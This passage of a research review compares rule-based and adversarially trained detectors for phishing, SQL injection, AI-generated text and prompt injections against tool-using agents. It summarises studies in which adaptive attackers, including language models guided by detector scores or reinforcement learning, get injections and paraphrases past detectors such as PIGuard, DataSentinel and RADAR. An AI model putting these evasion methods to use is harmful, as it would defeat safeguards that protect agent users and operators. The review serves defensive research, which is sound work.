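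Floris and colleagues built such a classifier. On the second dataset, with all the rules active, it caught 98.3% of attacks in the adaptive test without having trained on any evasions. Training on evasions raised this only to 98.4%. But on the first dataset, the same method caught 58.7% without training on evasions and 81.8% with it. The formula assumes that an attacker can turn each rule on or off independently, but a real edit may stop several rules from matching at once and cause others to match. Limiting the weights takes little effort and is worth trying first, though it can't be relied on to replace adversarial training.

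The learned weights suggest that the improvement also came from relying on different rules. Before adversarial training, a linear classifier put most of its weight on rules that WAF-A-MoLE could stop from matching, which made up more than a third of the total. Afterwards, it relied more on rules that WAF-A-MoLE couldn't avoid and on rules that WAF-A-MoLE's edits happened to trigger.

A detector that relies on rules the attacker can't avoid should also resist other attackers better, but one that relies on rules the edits trigger by accident may not, because a language model could disguise the same query without triggering those rules. Floris and colleagues used WAF-A-MoLE both to harden the detectors and to attack them, so their results don't separate the two effects. They suggest adding language models to the search in future work.

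The hardened detector in the firewall study cannot work without the expert rules, so the study also doesn't quite compare rules with machine learning. Two requests that match the same rules get the same score, whatever the weights. If an attacker finds a query that matches no rules, retraining can't distinguish it from the many harmless requests that also match none, so someone has to write a new rule. When the classifier is linear, an operator can copy its weights back into the firewall as new points, which gives the maintainers of a hand-built detector one way to respond to evasions.

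### Written rules applied by a language model

In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules against prompt injection in plain English rather than as patterns of characters, and had a language model apply them. One rule covers instructions for an agent to do more than the user requested. Another exempts instructions that the agent needs to follow to complete the user's task.

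When the agent is about to act, AgentWatcher first uses a language model to find the passages that most influenced the proposed action. It measures attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token as it processes the text of the action. It keeps three stretches of about 200 tokens each, to avoid missing an injection in a long document. A second, smaller language model, the monitor, then reads those passages along with the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. It gives a short explanation and decides whether the passages contain an injection.

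Wang and colleagues compared AgentWatcher with several existing detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and banking. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the injected task. Without a defence, 22% of attacks succeeded. The trained classifier PromptGuard reduced this to 13%, and PIGuard, also a trained classifier, to between 6% and 8%. With AgentWatcher, at most 1% succeeded. The comparison does not include false-positive rates, but the agent completed 73% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 71% with AgentWatcher and only 40% with PromptGuard.

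The differences were larger in long documents. On a set of government reports, direct injections succeeded 86% of the time without a defence. PromptGuard left the rate at 86%, PIGuard cut it to 80%, and AgentWatcher cut it to 6%. DataSentinel, another trained detector, cut the rate to 12%, but the score for the model's summaries of clean reports fell from 0.31 to 0.07. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that also takes its criteria from written instructions, cut the rate to 23% without lowering the summary score.

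These results are encouraging for explicit rules but provide little evidence about hand-built detectors in the usual sense, because the monitor that applies the rules is a language model with four billion parameters. By default, it is also fine-tuned on 20,000 examples, half of which contain injections that GPT-4o-mini was instructed to make hard to detect. AgentWatcher therefore partly resembles a hardened detector, although nobody selected the training injections for getting past the monitor.

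That extra training mattered little. Without it, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 2% on the basic AgentDojo attacks and from 6% to 7% on the government reports. Who wrote the rules also mattered little. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, attack success on AgentDojo stayed the same and the agent completed 69% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues did not compare the monitor with a version that had no rules, so its general ability to understand instructions may account for much of its success. That would also help explain why it did better than smaller classifiers.

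AgentWatcher was tested against language-model attackers that adapted to it. Wang and colleagues used PAIR and TAP, two methods in which a language model writes an attack and revises it based on the target's response. The attacker received responses from both the agent's model and the monitor, and aimed to fool both. On a set of code-completion tasks, PAIR succeeded 6% of the time and TAP 8%, compared with 55% and 60% without a defence. Four hand-written tricks aimed at the monitor succeeded between 3% and 9% of the time.

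This evidence is valuable because neither the phishing study nor the firewall study included an attacker of this kind. But it comes from only one dataset, and none of the rival detectors faced the same attacks. Wang and colleagues designed both the defence and its test, and they acknowledge that resisting strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult.

### Cleaning up the text first

A hand-built step can also protect a learned detector. Attackers sometimes misspell words, run them together or swap in look-alike characters so that a classifier no longer recognises them. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) used a spelling corrector and a tool that splits joined words to clean every email before classifying it. They trained the classifiers on cleaned email but not on any evasions.

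To test this, Kulal and colleagues attacked the classifiers with four programs that alter individual characters, guided by the classifier's output. One program, DeepWordBug, got 431 of 443 phishing emails past a logistic regression classifier. After the researchers cleaned the altered emails, the classifier caught 406 of the 431, or 94.2%. A version with only basic preprocessing caught 67 of 423, or 15.8%. The precision and recall reported on later, unaltered email imply a false-positive rate of about 4.4% with the additional cleaning and 3.8% without it.

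However, a support vector machine did worse with the extra cleaning against two of the four programs, falling from 85.1% to 77.5% on DeepWordBug's output. DeepWordBug attacked each version of the classifier separately, so the two versions faced different altered emails, which may explain some of the difference.

The attacks also ended before the cleaning began. While it was running, DeepWordBug succeeded as often against the classifier trained on cleaned email as against the other one. An attacker who could query the whole system, including the spelling corrector, would keep only the changes that survived correction. An attacker with a language model could get around the corrector more easily, since a fluent rewrite has no spelling mistakes to correct. Cleaning may be a simple defence against character tricks, but it doesn't replace training on rephrased text.

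### The comparisons side by side

None of these studies compares a maintained set of conventional rules with a hardened classifier on the same attacks by a language model that adapts to each detector. The table shows how close each study comes to this comparison (FPR is the false-positive rate).

| Study | Baseline | Training evasions | Attacker | Result | Was the hardened detector attacked again? |
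|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afane and colleagues, phishing | Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint | Rewrites by GPT-4 or Llama 3 | Language-model rewrites, without feedback | Filters caught 78% to 84% at 4% to 7% FPR; the best retrained classifier caught 94.4%, probably of different emails, at an unknown FPR | No |
| Dugan and colleagues, AI text | Binoculars, a partly hand-built detector | Paraphrases by RADAR's own paraphraser | DIPPER paraphrases, without feedback | Binoculars caught 80.3% and RADAR 67.3%, at 5% FPR | Not adaptively in this test |
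| Floris and colleagues, SQL injection | Expert rules at their best setting | Edited queries from WAF-A-MoLE | The same program, guided by scores | Detection rose from 45.9% to 84.9% on one dataset and from 59.5% to 95.1% on the other, at 1% FPR | Yes, for one round |
| Wang and colleagues, prompt injection | Trained classifiers, including PromptGuard and PIGuard | Injections by GPT-4o-mini, for AgentWatcher's default monitor | Fixed benchmark attacks | At most 1% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded with AgentWatcher, against 6% to 13% with those two classifiers; FPR not given | AgentWatcher was, with 3% to 9% success; its rivals were not |
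| Kulal and colleagues, phishing | Classifier with basic preprocessing | None; the defence was text cleaning | Character edits, guided by the classifier's output | Logistic regression recovered 94.2% of successful DeepWordBug evasions, against 15.8% for the baseline, at about 4% FPR | No hardened detector; the attack did not include the cleaning step |

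## Does training against one attacker protect against another?

The firewall experiment used the same program to harden the detector and to attack it, so it couldn't show whether the protection would hold against a different attacker. Studies that tested this have had mixed results. Training on paraphrases by one language model helped a prompt-injection detector resist adaptive attacks by another. But an AI-text detector trained on one evader's output failed against a second evader built the same way. Protection has carried over best when the training evasions were varied or came from a strong attacker, and worst when they came from a single narrow source.

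### A prompt-injection detector against a stronger attacker

The best evidence for transfer comes from Liu and colleagues. Their detector, CAD (context-aware detection), classifies a tool's output one sentence at a time and deletes the sentences it flags before the agent reads the rest. Suppose a user makes a request *q* and the agent retrieves a document *D*. CAD describes each sentence *s* in the document by two embeddings placed side by side:

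φ(*s*) and φ(*q*, *D*) − φ(*q*, *D* without *s*)

Here φ is a fixed language model that turns text into 1,024 numbers. The first embedding represents the sentence on its own, and the second represents how much the sentence changes the combined request and document. For example, an order to transfer money looks suspicious on its own but unremarkable in an invoice the user has asked the agent to pay. A small neural network turns the 2,048 numbers into a probability that the sentence is malicious, and adversarial training adjusts only this network.

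DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the training paraphrases without feedback from the detector. For the attack, Liu and colleagues used AutoDojo with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did get feedback. The test therefore changed both the model that wrote the evasions and the search method.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack built to replace the fixed injections that most benchmarks use. The attacker controls a piece of text, such as a hotel review, that an agent will read while working for different users. AutoDojo plants an injection in that text and scores it by the number of user requests in which the agent carries it out. The search starts with injections from earlier attacks, ranked by score. In each iteration, a language model studies the ranking, guesses what kind of defence is in use and writes a new injection, which AutoDojo scores and adds to the ranking.

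The attacker never sees the detector's scores or verdicts and doesn't know which detector is in place. It has only general knowledge from published research about the kinds of defence an agent might have. Liu and colleagues allowed it six iterations per injected task.

They first tested CAD without adversarial training, alongside ten existing defences. The table leaves out two that only reword the agent's prompt. The agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. AgentDyn is a harder benchmark than AgentDojo because its tasks are longer and it includes tools that were not in CAD's training.

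| Defence | AgentDojo, static attack | AgentDojo, AutoDojo | AgentDyn, static attack | AgentDyn, AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed (AgentDojo / AgentDyn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 35.1% | 65.8% / 46.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 56.1% | 49.7% | 48.4% | 35.6% | 62.6% / 36.7% |
| Segment | 53.8% | 22.9% | 45.4% | 32.0% | 57.1% / 28.3% |
| PromptLocate | 43.8% | 21.0% | 47.2% | 33.6% | 60.5% / 48.3% |
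| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 22.4% | 31.8% | 64.2% / 40.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 4.2% | 17.8% | 44.5% / 20.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.9% | 16.0% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 47.4% / 0.0% |
| Progent | 7.9% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 8.2% | 62.0% / 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.5% | 6.1% | 3.4% | 9.9% | 49.1% / 18.3% |
| CAD, not hardened | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 8.6% | 57.6% / 36.7% |

PIGuard blocked every static attack on AgentDojo but let through 26.7% of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues had reported a similar rate for PIGuard, 28.0%. The adaptive attacks succeeded most often in the banking tasks, at 56.2%, compared with 15.2% in the Slack tasks and 8.6% in the travel tasks. Progent and DRIFT resisted attacks better, but they restrict which actions the agent may take, so they aren't detectors in the same sense.

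AutoDojo was sometimes weaker than the static injections. It succeeded less often against the agent with no defence, and less than half as often against Segment. One likely reason is that AutoDojo returns the best injection it wrote itself, even if one of its starting examples scored higher. A real attacker would keep whichever injection worked better, so the higher of the two success rates is the better guide to the risk.

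CAD's 19-point lead over PIGuard under adaptive attack can't be due to training on paraphrases, because this version of CAD wasn't trained on any. The lead also depends on which model runs the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo succeeded 10.5% of the time against CAD and 4.8% against PIGuard. However, that agent finished only 33.8% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks with PIGuard, compared with 51.6% with CAD.

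### What the paraphrases added

Liu and colleagues then trained CAD further with different values of α, the share of the training loss that comes from evasions. These are the results under AutoDojo for the versions that trained on paraphrases:

| α | AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn, ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
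| 0 (not hardened) | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.6% | 36.7% |
| 0.001 | 8.1% | 58.8% | 10.4% | 27.8% |
| 0.005 | 6.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 50.5% | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, the paraphrases clearly helped at α = 0.01 and above. The 95% confidence interval there is about 3.3% to 4.3% with the paraphrases, well below the 6.3% to 9.7% for the original CAD. At α = 0.005 the intervals overlap, so that improvement could be due to chance.

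The results for larger values of α are harder to interpret, because a detector can stop every attack by deleting nearly everything the agent reads. On AgentDyn, the version with α = 0.05 let 1.6% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed only 3.3% of its ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues report completed tasks instead of a false-positive rate. Without a comparison at equal false-positive rates, it is unclear whether the detector stopped more attacks by detecting them better or by deleting more text.

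Moving the original detector's threshold between 0.25 and 0.75 left the success rate on AgentDojo at 7% to 8%, so adversarial training had an effect that a moderate change of threshold did not. A much lower threshold might still have had a similar effect, since classifiers of this kind often give scores very close to 0 or 1.

The results are clearer when split by task suite. With α at 0.05, attack success in the banking suite fell from 5.6% to zero, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before (56%). That is strong evidence that the detector had become better at separating injections from other text. In the Slack suite, attack success fell from 14.3% to zero, while completed tasks fell from 67% to 57%. The travel suite also had no successful attacks, but completed tasks fell from 50% to 12%. Results were worst in the GitHub suite, where attack success fell only from 8.3% to 4.3%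 and completed tasks fell from 50% to 5%. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α separately for each use, with a value near zero for GitHub and a much larger one for banking.

Some of the drop in completed tasks may not come from the paraphrases. At α = 0, Liu and colleagues used the original classifier, whereas every other version went through three more rounds of training. On AgentDyn, raising α, the weight on the paraphrases, from 0 to 0.001 reduced completed tasks from 36.7% to 27.8% without making the agent any safer. Such a small weight seems unlikely to have caused that drop, but the extra training could have. A version with the same extra training on ordinary data alone would have shown whether it did.

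The protection also varied with the agent's model. When Qwen3-235B ran the agent, AutoDojo succeeded in 42.5% of cases in AgentDyn's everyday-assistant suite at α = 0.001 and in 28.0% at α = 0.01. Raising α to 0.05 cut this to 1.0%, but at that setting the agent completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks.

It is also unclear whether Liu and colleagues ran a new AutoDojo search against each hardened classifier or reused injections optimised against the original CAD. The appendix describes AutoDojo as using the outcome of each attempt against "the target model and defense", which suggests a new search each time, but it doesn't specify that they repeated the search for all 27 classifiers trained on paraphrases (nine values of α with three random seeds each). If they reused injections, the attack wasn't adapted to the hardening, and a new search might succeed more often. The result would still be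 evidence that training against one attacker protects against another, because the training paraphrases came from a different model and method.

### One hardened detector against sixteen attacks

Li and colleagues tested transfer more broadly, although on AI-text detection and mostly against attackers that weren't language models. Their GREATER system trains a detector based on XLM-RoBERTa, a medium-sized language model, alongside an attacker that swaps words. The attacker first uses a second model to estimate which words matter most to the detector. It alters the embeddings of those words, maps the results back to real words of the same part of speech, and swaps them in one at a time until the detector classifies the text as human. It then restores any original words it didn't need to replace. The detector and attacker both update at every training step, so the attacker adapts as the detector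 changes.

The tests covered ten attacks that alter text without querying the detector, such as paraphrasing with DIPPER or mixing in words from other languages, and six that exploit the detector's output or internal state. An attack succeeded if the detector had caught a machine-written text but then passed the altered version as human, even if its meaning had changed. In one example that Li and colleagues print, the Battle of Amiens becomes the "Exam of Amiens".

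On average, 45.2% of attacks succeeded against the detector without adversarial training and 5.53% against GREATER, the hardened detector. In the version published at ACL 2025, Li and colleagues report a lead of 0.67 percentage points over the best earlier defence, OUTFOX. That understates the lead, because OUTFOX's average of 6.20% covers only the alterations made without queries. On those, GREATER averaged 1.78%, a lead of 4.42 points. On the six attacks that exploit the detector, GREATER averaged 12.42% and the next best defence, CERT-ED, 17.52%.

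The individual results are more useful than the averages, because several of the defences used the same underlying model and differed in what they trained on. Each figure is the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Training evasions | Character and formatting edits | DIPPER paraphrases | Typos added during generation, then corrected | TextFooler (word swaps guided by the detector) | GREATER's own attacker |
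|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 70.6% | 60.1% | 72.3% | 96.6% |
| Character and formatting edits | 4.6% | 54.7% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| Paraphrases made without feedback | 32.3% | 6.3% | 59.7% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| Paraphrases by an attacker that learns (RADAR) | 18.8% | 2.1% | 41.5% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
| GREATER's word swaps | 8.9% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 46.1% |

Training on character edits worked well against character edits but did little against other attacks. Training on paraphrases made without feedback had the same weakness. Koike and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with DIPPER's paraphrases. GREATER's training carried over much better to other attacks, even to paraphrasing, which rearranges whole sentences instead of swapping single words.

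The attacker that GREATER trained against had succeeded more often than any other attack on the detector without adversarial training. It still got 46.1% of texts past the hardened detector, though it needed about 191 queries per text instead of 63. GREATER therefore shows that training against a strong attacker can protect against weaker ones, but not whether it protects against a new attacker of similar strength, which a defender facing a better language model needs to know.

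Language models also played a fairly small part in these tests. DIPPER's paraphrases were a serious threat to the detector without adversarial training, but giving the generator an example of human writing to imitate fooled that detector only 1.4% of the time, and rewording the generator's prompt never did. The hardened detector could hardly improve on those last two results. DIPPER paraphrased without feedback, so no large language model adapted to the hardened detector in these tests.

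Li and colleagues give no false-positive rates with the comparison, so RADAR or GREATER could have done better partly because it flags more text. That seems unlikely to explain everything, because training on character edits or paraphrases made some attacks less successful but not others. A detector that simply flagged more text should have improved against all of them.

### When the protection did not carry over

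Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *GradEscape*, found much less transfer. Their evader is a language model with 139 million parameters, trained with the detector's gradient to rewrite machine text. A gradient can't normally pass through the choice of a word, because each word is either chosen or not, so GradEscape gives the detector an average of the candidate words' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Training can then use the gradient of the detector's loss to adjust those probabilities, while other loss terms keep the rewrite close to the original in wording and meaning.

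As a defence, Meng and colleagues collected rewrites from one GradEscape evader, labelled them as machine-written and retrained the detector on them. Retraining on 200 rewrites of news articles generated by GROVER, an older language model, reduced the evasion rate to 11.0%. Most of that protection disappeared against a different evader trained with the same method, and the evasion rate rose to 71.2%. They attribute the difference to randomness in the evader's training.

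This result is striking but needs some caution. It is unclear from the description whether the second evader learned from the original detector or the retrained one. If it learned from the retrained one, the attack was adaptive and its success is less surprising. The figures also come from the dataset on which the detector was weakest before any attack. It flagged 14.8% of human-written articles there, compared with 0.6% to 3.4% in the three other datasets. Meng and colleagues suggest that GROVER's articles differ little from human ones in content. If so, the detector would have to rely on small differences in expression, which GradEscape alters.

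The training evasions were also few and came from one source, so the retrained detector may have learned only that evader's patterns. Meng and colleagues didn't examine what it had learned.

*PromptSleuth*, a paper on detecting prompt injections, reports a similar failure in its appendix. A fine-tuned detector classified its own data perfectly but missed 85 of 100 altered attacks.

LAMLAD, a system from December 2025, uses language models to disguise Android malware. In tests of the system, adding 200 evasions to the training data made the malware detectors harder to fool, but attacks driven by Gemini remained the most successful. A defender who tests only against a weaker attacking model could therefore overestimate the protection.

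### Why the results differ

Whether the protection carries over depends partly on how varied and strong the training evasions are. Liu and colleagues' paraphrases came in seven styles, including polite prose, invented dialogue and text that resembles machine data. Ma and colleagues give AutoDojo's language model a list of strategies, including a fluent paragraph, a dialogue and an entry that looks like the surrounding tool output. At least the first two match styles that CAD trained on, and two people, Xinhang Ma and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, worked on both projects. CAD never trained on AutoDojo's injections, but its training probably covered more of the likely attacks than training designed by an unrelated team would have. Liu and colleagues didn't test training on fewer styles, or hold some back for the attack, so there is no direct measure of how much the variety helped.

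There is better evidence that training against a stronger attacker helps. When Li and colleagues let GREATER's attacker make more queries during training, the success rate of DIPPER's paraphrases against the finished detector fell from 10.8% to 3.45%. In the same study, TextFooler succeeded 14.5% of the time against RADAR, whose paraphraser learns from the detector, and 70.0% of the time against the detector trained on paraphrases made without feedback. This gap may also reflect the strength of the training attacker, but the two defences differ in other respects too.

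CAD shows that feedback isn't always necessary, since its paraphrases were made without any. One possible reason is that an embedding model had already largely grouped different wordings of the same instruction, so the small network on top had less to learn. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the underlying model matters. When they applied GREATER to other classifiers, the success rate of paraphrasing fell from 82.0% to 1.7% on XLM-RoBERTa Large, the largest, but only from 63.6% to 35.6% on ALBERT Base, the smallest. Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa Base ended up more robust than DeBERTa Large.

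Context might help a detector generalise, because a rewrite can change how an instruction sounds without making it more relevant to the user's request. Liu and colleagues tested the role of context by removing parts of CAD's input, but only in the version without adversarial training. On AgentDojo, the removals made little difference. On AgentDyn, removing the sentences around the one being inspected lowered adaptive attack success from 8.6% to 4.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 36.7% to 16.7%. Removing the user's request reduced attack success to 7.5% and task completion to 28.3%. Context therefore mainly helped CAD leave harmless sentences alone. Whether it also helps adversarial training carry over from one attacker to another remains untested.

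Context can't help much in some tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how precisely they specify the action, and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. If someone asks an agent to work through the to-do list in an email, for example, a detector that compares each sentence with the request will struggle to tell an injected item from a real one, however many paraphrases it has trained on.

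Another explanation is that protection fades as attacks become less like the training evasions. This is certainly true in simple cases, such as the detector that learned to catch character edits and missed paraphrases. But the name of the method is a poor guide to how similar two attacks are. GREATER trained on word swaps and resisted paraphrasing, while the detector in the GradEscape study failed against a second run of the method it had trained on. Protection presumably depends on how far the new evasions are from the training evasions in the detector's representation. To test this, researchers would need to measure that distance for several attacks on the same hardened detector and check whether it predicts which ones succeed.

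The last possibility is that some detectors learn to recognise the attack itself and others learn the style of whoever wrote the evasions. CAD provides some indirect evidence, because Liu and colleagues also trained on altered embeddings, which carry no author's style. At α = 0.01, AutoDojo succeeded on AgentDojo 4.2% of the time against the versions trained on embeddings and 3.8% against those trained on paraphrases, and the agent completed about half its ordinary tasks with either. Most of the benefit at that setting therefore doesn't depend on recognising DeepSeek's writing. It may come from treating a wider range of sentences as malicious, which would also explain why ordinary tasks suffered.

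CERT-ED gives similar evidence for AI-text detectors. It trains the detector on texts with words deleted at random, so the detector can't learn a particular attacker's patterns. Li and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded 11.1% of the time against it, far less often than against the detectors trained on character edits or on paraphrases made without feedback. DIPPER's paraphrases still succeeded 32.1% of the time.

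Meng and colleagues tried to remove style as a cue by having Llama 3 rewrite all the training texts, human and machine alike, and every new text before the detector classified it. On three of their four datasets, the detector remained 94% to 98% accurate, and most of the evasion methods they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. On GROVER's articles, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 60.9%, and the detector flagged 64.3% of human-written articles. This supports their view that the GROVER detector had relied heavily on style. It is less clear why the other detectors became more robust, because rewriting a text may simply undo the evader's small changes before the detector classifies it.

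SheepDog, a fake-news detector from 2023, was trained on news articles restyled by a language model to give each article the same verdict in every style. This makes sense for fake news because rewriting a false story doesn't make it true, and the same reasoning applies to phishing and prompt injections. AI-text detectors have a harder task, since a text's style may be most of the evidence that a machine wrote it.

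An experiment could test whether a detector learns to recognize the attack itself or the style of the model that wrote it. Researchers could train one detector on 1,000 evasions from a single language model and another on 200 from each of five, then attack both with a sixth model. They would also need to measure false positives on harmless text reworded by the training models. If the second detector caught many more of the sixth model's evasions with no more false positives, a defender would know to add more source models instead of generating more text from one.

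## What happens when the attacker adapts to the detector?

A detector can stop nearly every static attack and still fail against an attacker who tests evasions on it and revises the ones it catches. Nasr and colleagues got past three prompt-injection detectors this way in at least 90% of cases. Researchers have tested far fewer hardened detectors against such attacks, and the results vary widely. The hardened web firewall still caught 85% to 95% of evasions made by a program that edits queries at random. RADAR, the AI-text detector trained against its own paraphraser, caught only 3% of texts rewritten using its scores. Part of the difference comes from what the attacker can observe and how many tries they get.

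### What an attacker can learn from a detector

An attacker with a full copy of the detector can follow its gradient, but for text they still have to turn the altered embeddings back into words. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly. Full access also lets the attacker make as many attempts as their hardware allows without the defender seeing any of them.

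An attacker can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt if the detector returns a score, but not if it returns only a verdict. Nasr and colleagues point out that a search guided only by success or failure is more or less random guessing. To get around this, their program had a second language model read the target system's response to each attempt and rate the attempt from 1 to 10. An attacker with a language model may therefore need less information from the detector, because the model can estimate which failed attempt came closest.

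An attacker with no access to the detector can practise on a substitute, such as another detector that anyone can download. This may not weaken the attack much. When Cheng and colleagues attacked RADAR, rewriting guided by other detectors had most of the effect on detection that rewriting guided by RADAR's own scores had.

Attackers also do better when they know how a detector works. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, they probably came from an injected instruction. When Llama 3.3 70B ran the agent, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

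### Prompt-injection detectors under a guided search

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences. Four were detectors, and the others changed the agent's prompt, trained the agent's model to resist attacks, or relied on a secret the attacker was not supposed to know. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

For the four detectors, they used 80 combinations of a user's task and an injected task from AgentDojo. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the injections, eight at a time, and a program kept a varied pool of the most promising ones for it to improve. The attacker saw the detector's score and verdict for each attempt and could make up to 800 queries per combination. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the injected task. These are the results when Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran the agent:

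| Detector | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack but only 29% of the adaptive ones. The other three detectors missed many static attacks and stopped only 6% to 10% of the adaptive ones. Much of the rise in attack success against those three has little to do with the detectors, because the same search also raised success against the unprotected agent from 30% to 100%. All four detectors slowed the attacker down, but even against PIGuard, half of the successful searches took 46 queries or fewer.

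The figure for Protect AI covers fewer attacks than the others because Nasr and colleagues left out injected tasks that the detector made impossible by deleting the information the attacker wanted. They don't give false-positive rates, but Protect AI and PIGuard seem to have flagged a lot of harmless text. With either in place, the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as it did with no detector (last column).

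The results also depended on the model running the agent. With GPT-5 Mini, static attacks never succeeded, with or without a detector. Adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time with no detector, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. A developer who tested this agent only with static attacks would have seen no difference between the detectors and no reason to use one.

AutoDojo couldn't see the detector's scores and had far fewer tries, and it succeeded against PIGuard in only about 27% of cases. The agent and some of the tasks were also different, so access to scores and extra tries can't account for the whole gap. Still, attacks can clearly succeed against PIGuard more than 27% of the time.

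PromptGuard, Protect AI and PIGuard are small language models that their developers fine-tuned on ordinary prompts and known jailbreaks or injections. Google has not made public how it trained Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues don't say that any of the four detectors was trained on evasions a language model wrote to get past it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an adaptive attacker can defeat an ordinary learned detector, but it doesn't show how much training on such evasions would have helped.

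### Defences that had trained against attacks

Of the 12, DataSentinel was the closest to a hardened detector. It asks a language model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably redirected it, so DataSentinel flags the text. Its developers fine-tuned the model with a min-max objective, as in adversarial training, and reported that DataSentinel caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones.

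Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to attack DataSentinel by reinforcement learning. For each example, the attacking model ran 32 sessions of five attempts, seeing the response and a score after each attempt. It failed almost completely at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked, refined them quickly, and got past DataSentinel in every case. The attack also had to make the target model switch tasks, from judging the sentiment of messages to checking them for spam, or the reverse. The target did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

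The test used only two tasks, which are so similar that the injected instruction may have been unusually hard to distinguish from a legitimate one. It still shows that a min-max objective does not guarantee resistance to adaptive attacks. The training covers only the attacks that the inner search can find, and DataSentinel's training evidently did not cover this one.

Three other defences trained the agent's own model on attacks made by simple rules and optimisation programs. Against one of them, Meta SecAlign, AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the guided search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues argue from this, and from earlier work on images, that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. They say that only training that searches for new attacks as the model learns has made models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack it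 searched for. If they are right, RADAR's method should work better than training on a set of paraphrases generated once. However, RADAR did very badly under adaptive attack, while Liu and colleagues' injection detector, which trained on a fixed set, did fairly well. The argument may hold when everything else is equal, but nobody has tested the two methods on one detector with the same adaptive attacker.

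### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections by hand and watched the agent respond, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. The participants and the guided search both attacked 29 of the same combinations of task, defence and model. At least one participant succeeded against each of the 29, while the search succeeded against 69% of them.

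The comparison is a little unfair to the search, which ran once per combination while many people worked on each one separately. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. So the search was about as good as a skilled individual, and the crowd's advantage came from having many people with different ideas. A defender who sees one automated attack fail doesn't learn much about what a few hundred people could do.

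The competition also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a detector. For five of the six models tested, a higher share succeeded with PromptGuard in place than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 23.8% with the detector and 9.3% without. This is probably because different people, or the same people with more practice, submitted to the two challenges. PromptGuard is very unlikely to have made the injections more persuasive.

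### AI-text detectors

StealthRL, the paraphrasing attack by Ranganath and Ramesh, adapts only before the test. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 machine-written texts. The model wrote eight paraphrases of each text, two detectors scored them, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write paraphrases like the low-scoring ones. Three passes through the data produced about 240,000 scored paraphrases.

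The test used 14,656 machine-written texts, with thresholds set on 15,310 human ones. These are the true-positive rates at 1% false positives:

| Detector | Scores used to train the attacker? | Unaltered text | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
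| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Mean | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

MAGE provides the most convincing evidence. The other three detectors missed most machine text before anyone altered it, so their detection rates had less room to fall. MAGE caught 84.3% of the unaltered texts and most of the plain paraphrases, yet StealthRL got nine in ten past it without having trained on its scores. Two further runs with different random seeds gave almost the same mean, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of seed.

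Ranganath and Ramesh also tested a version of Cheng and colleagues' adversarial paraphrasing, which left the mean true-positive rate at 21.7%. This result probably understates the original attack's strength, because their version chose the best of four complete paraphrases, while the original chooses each token from up to 50 candidates. A third attack, AuthorMist, used reinforcement learning like StealthRL but trained against only one detector, and it left the mean at 20.3%. Training against two detectors may have made StealthRL more general, although the attacks differ in other ways.

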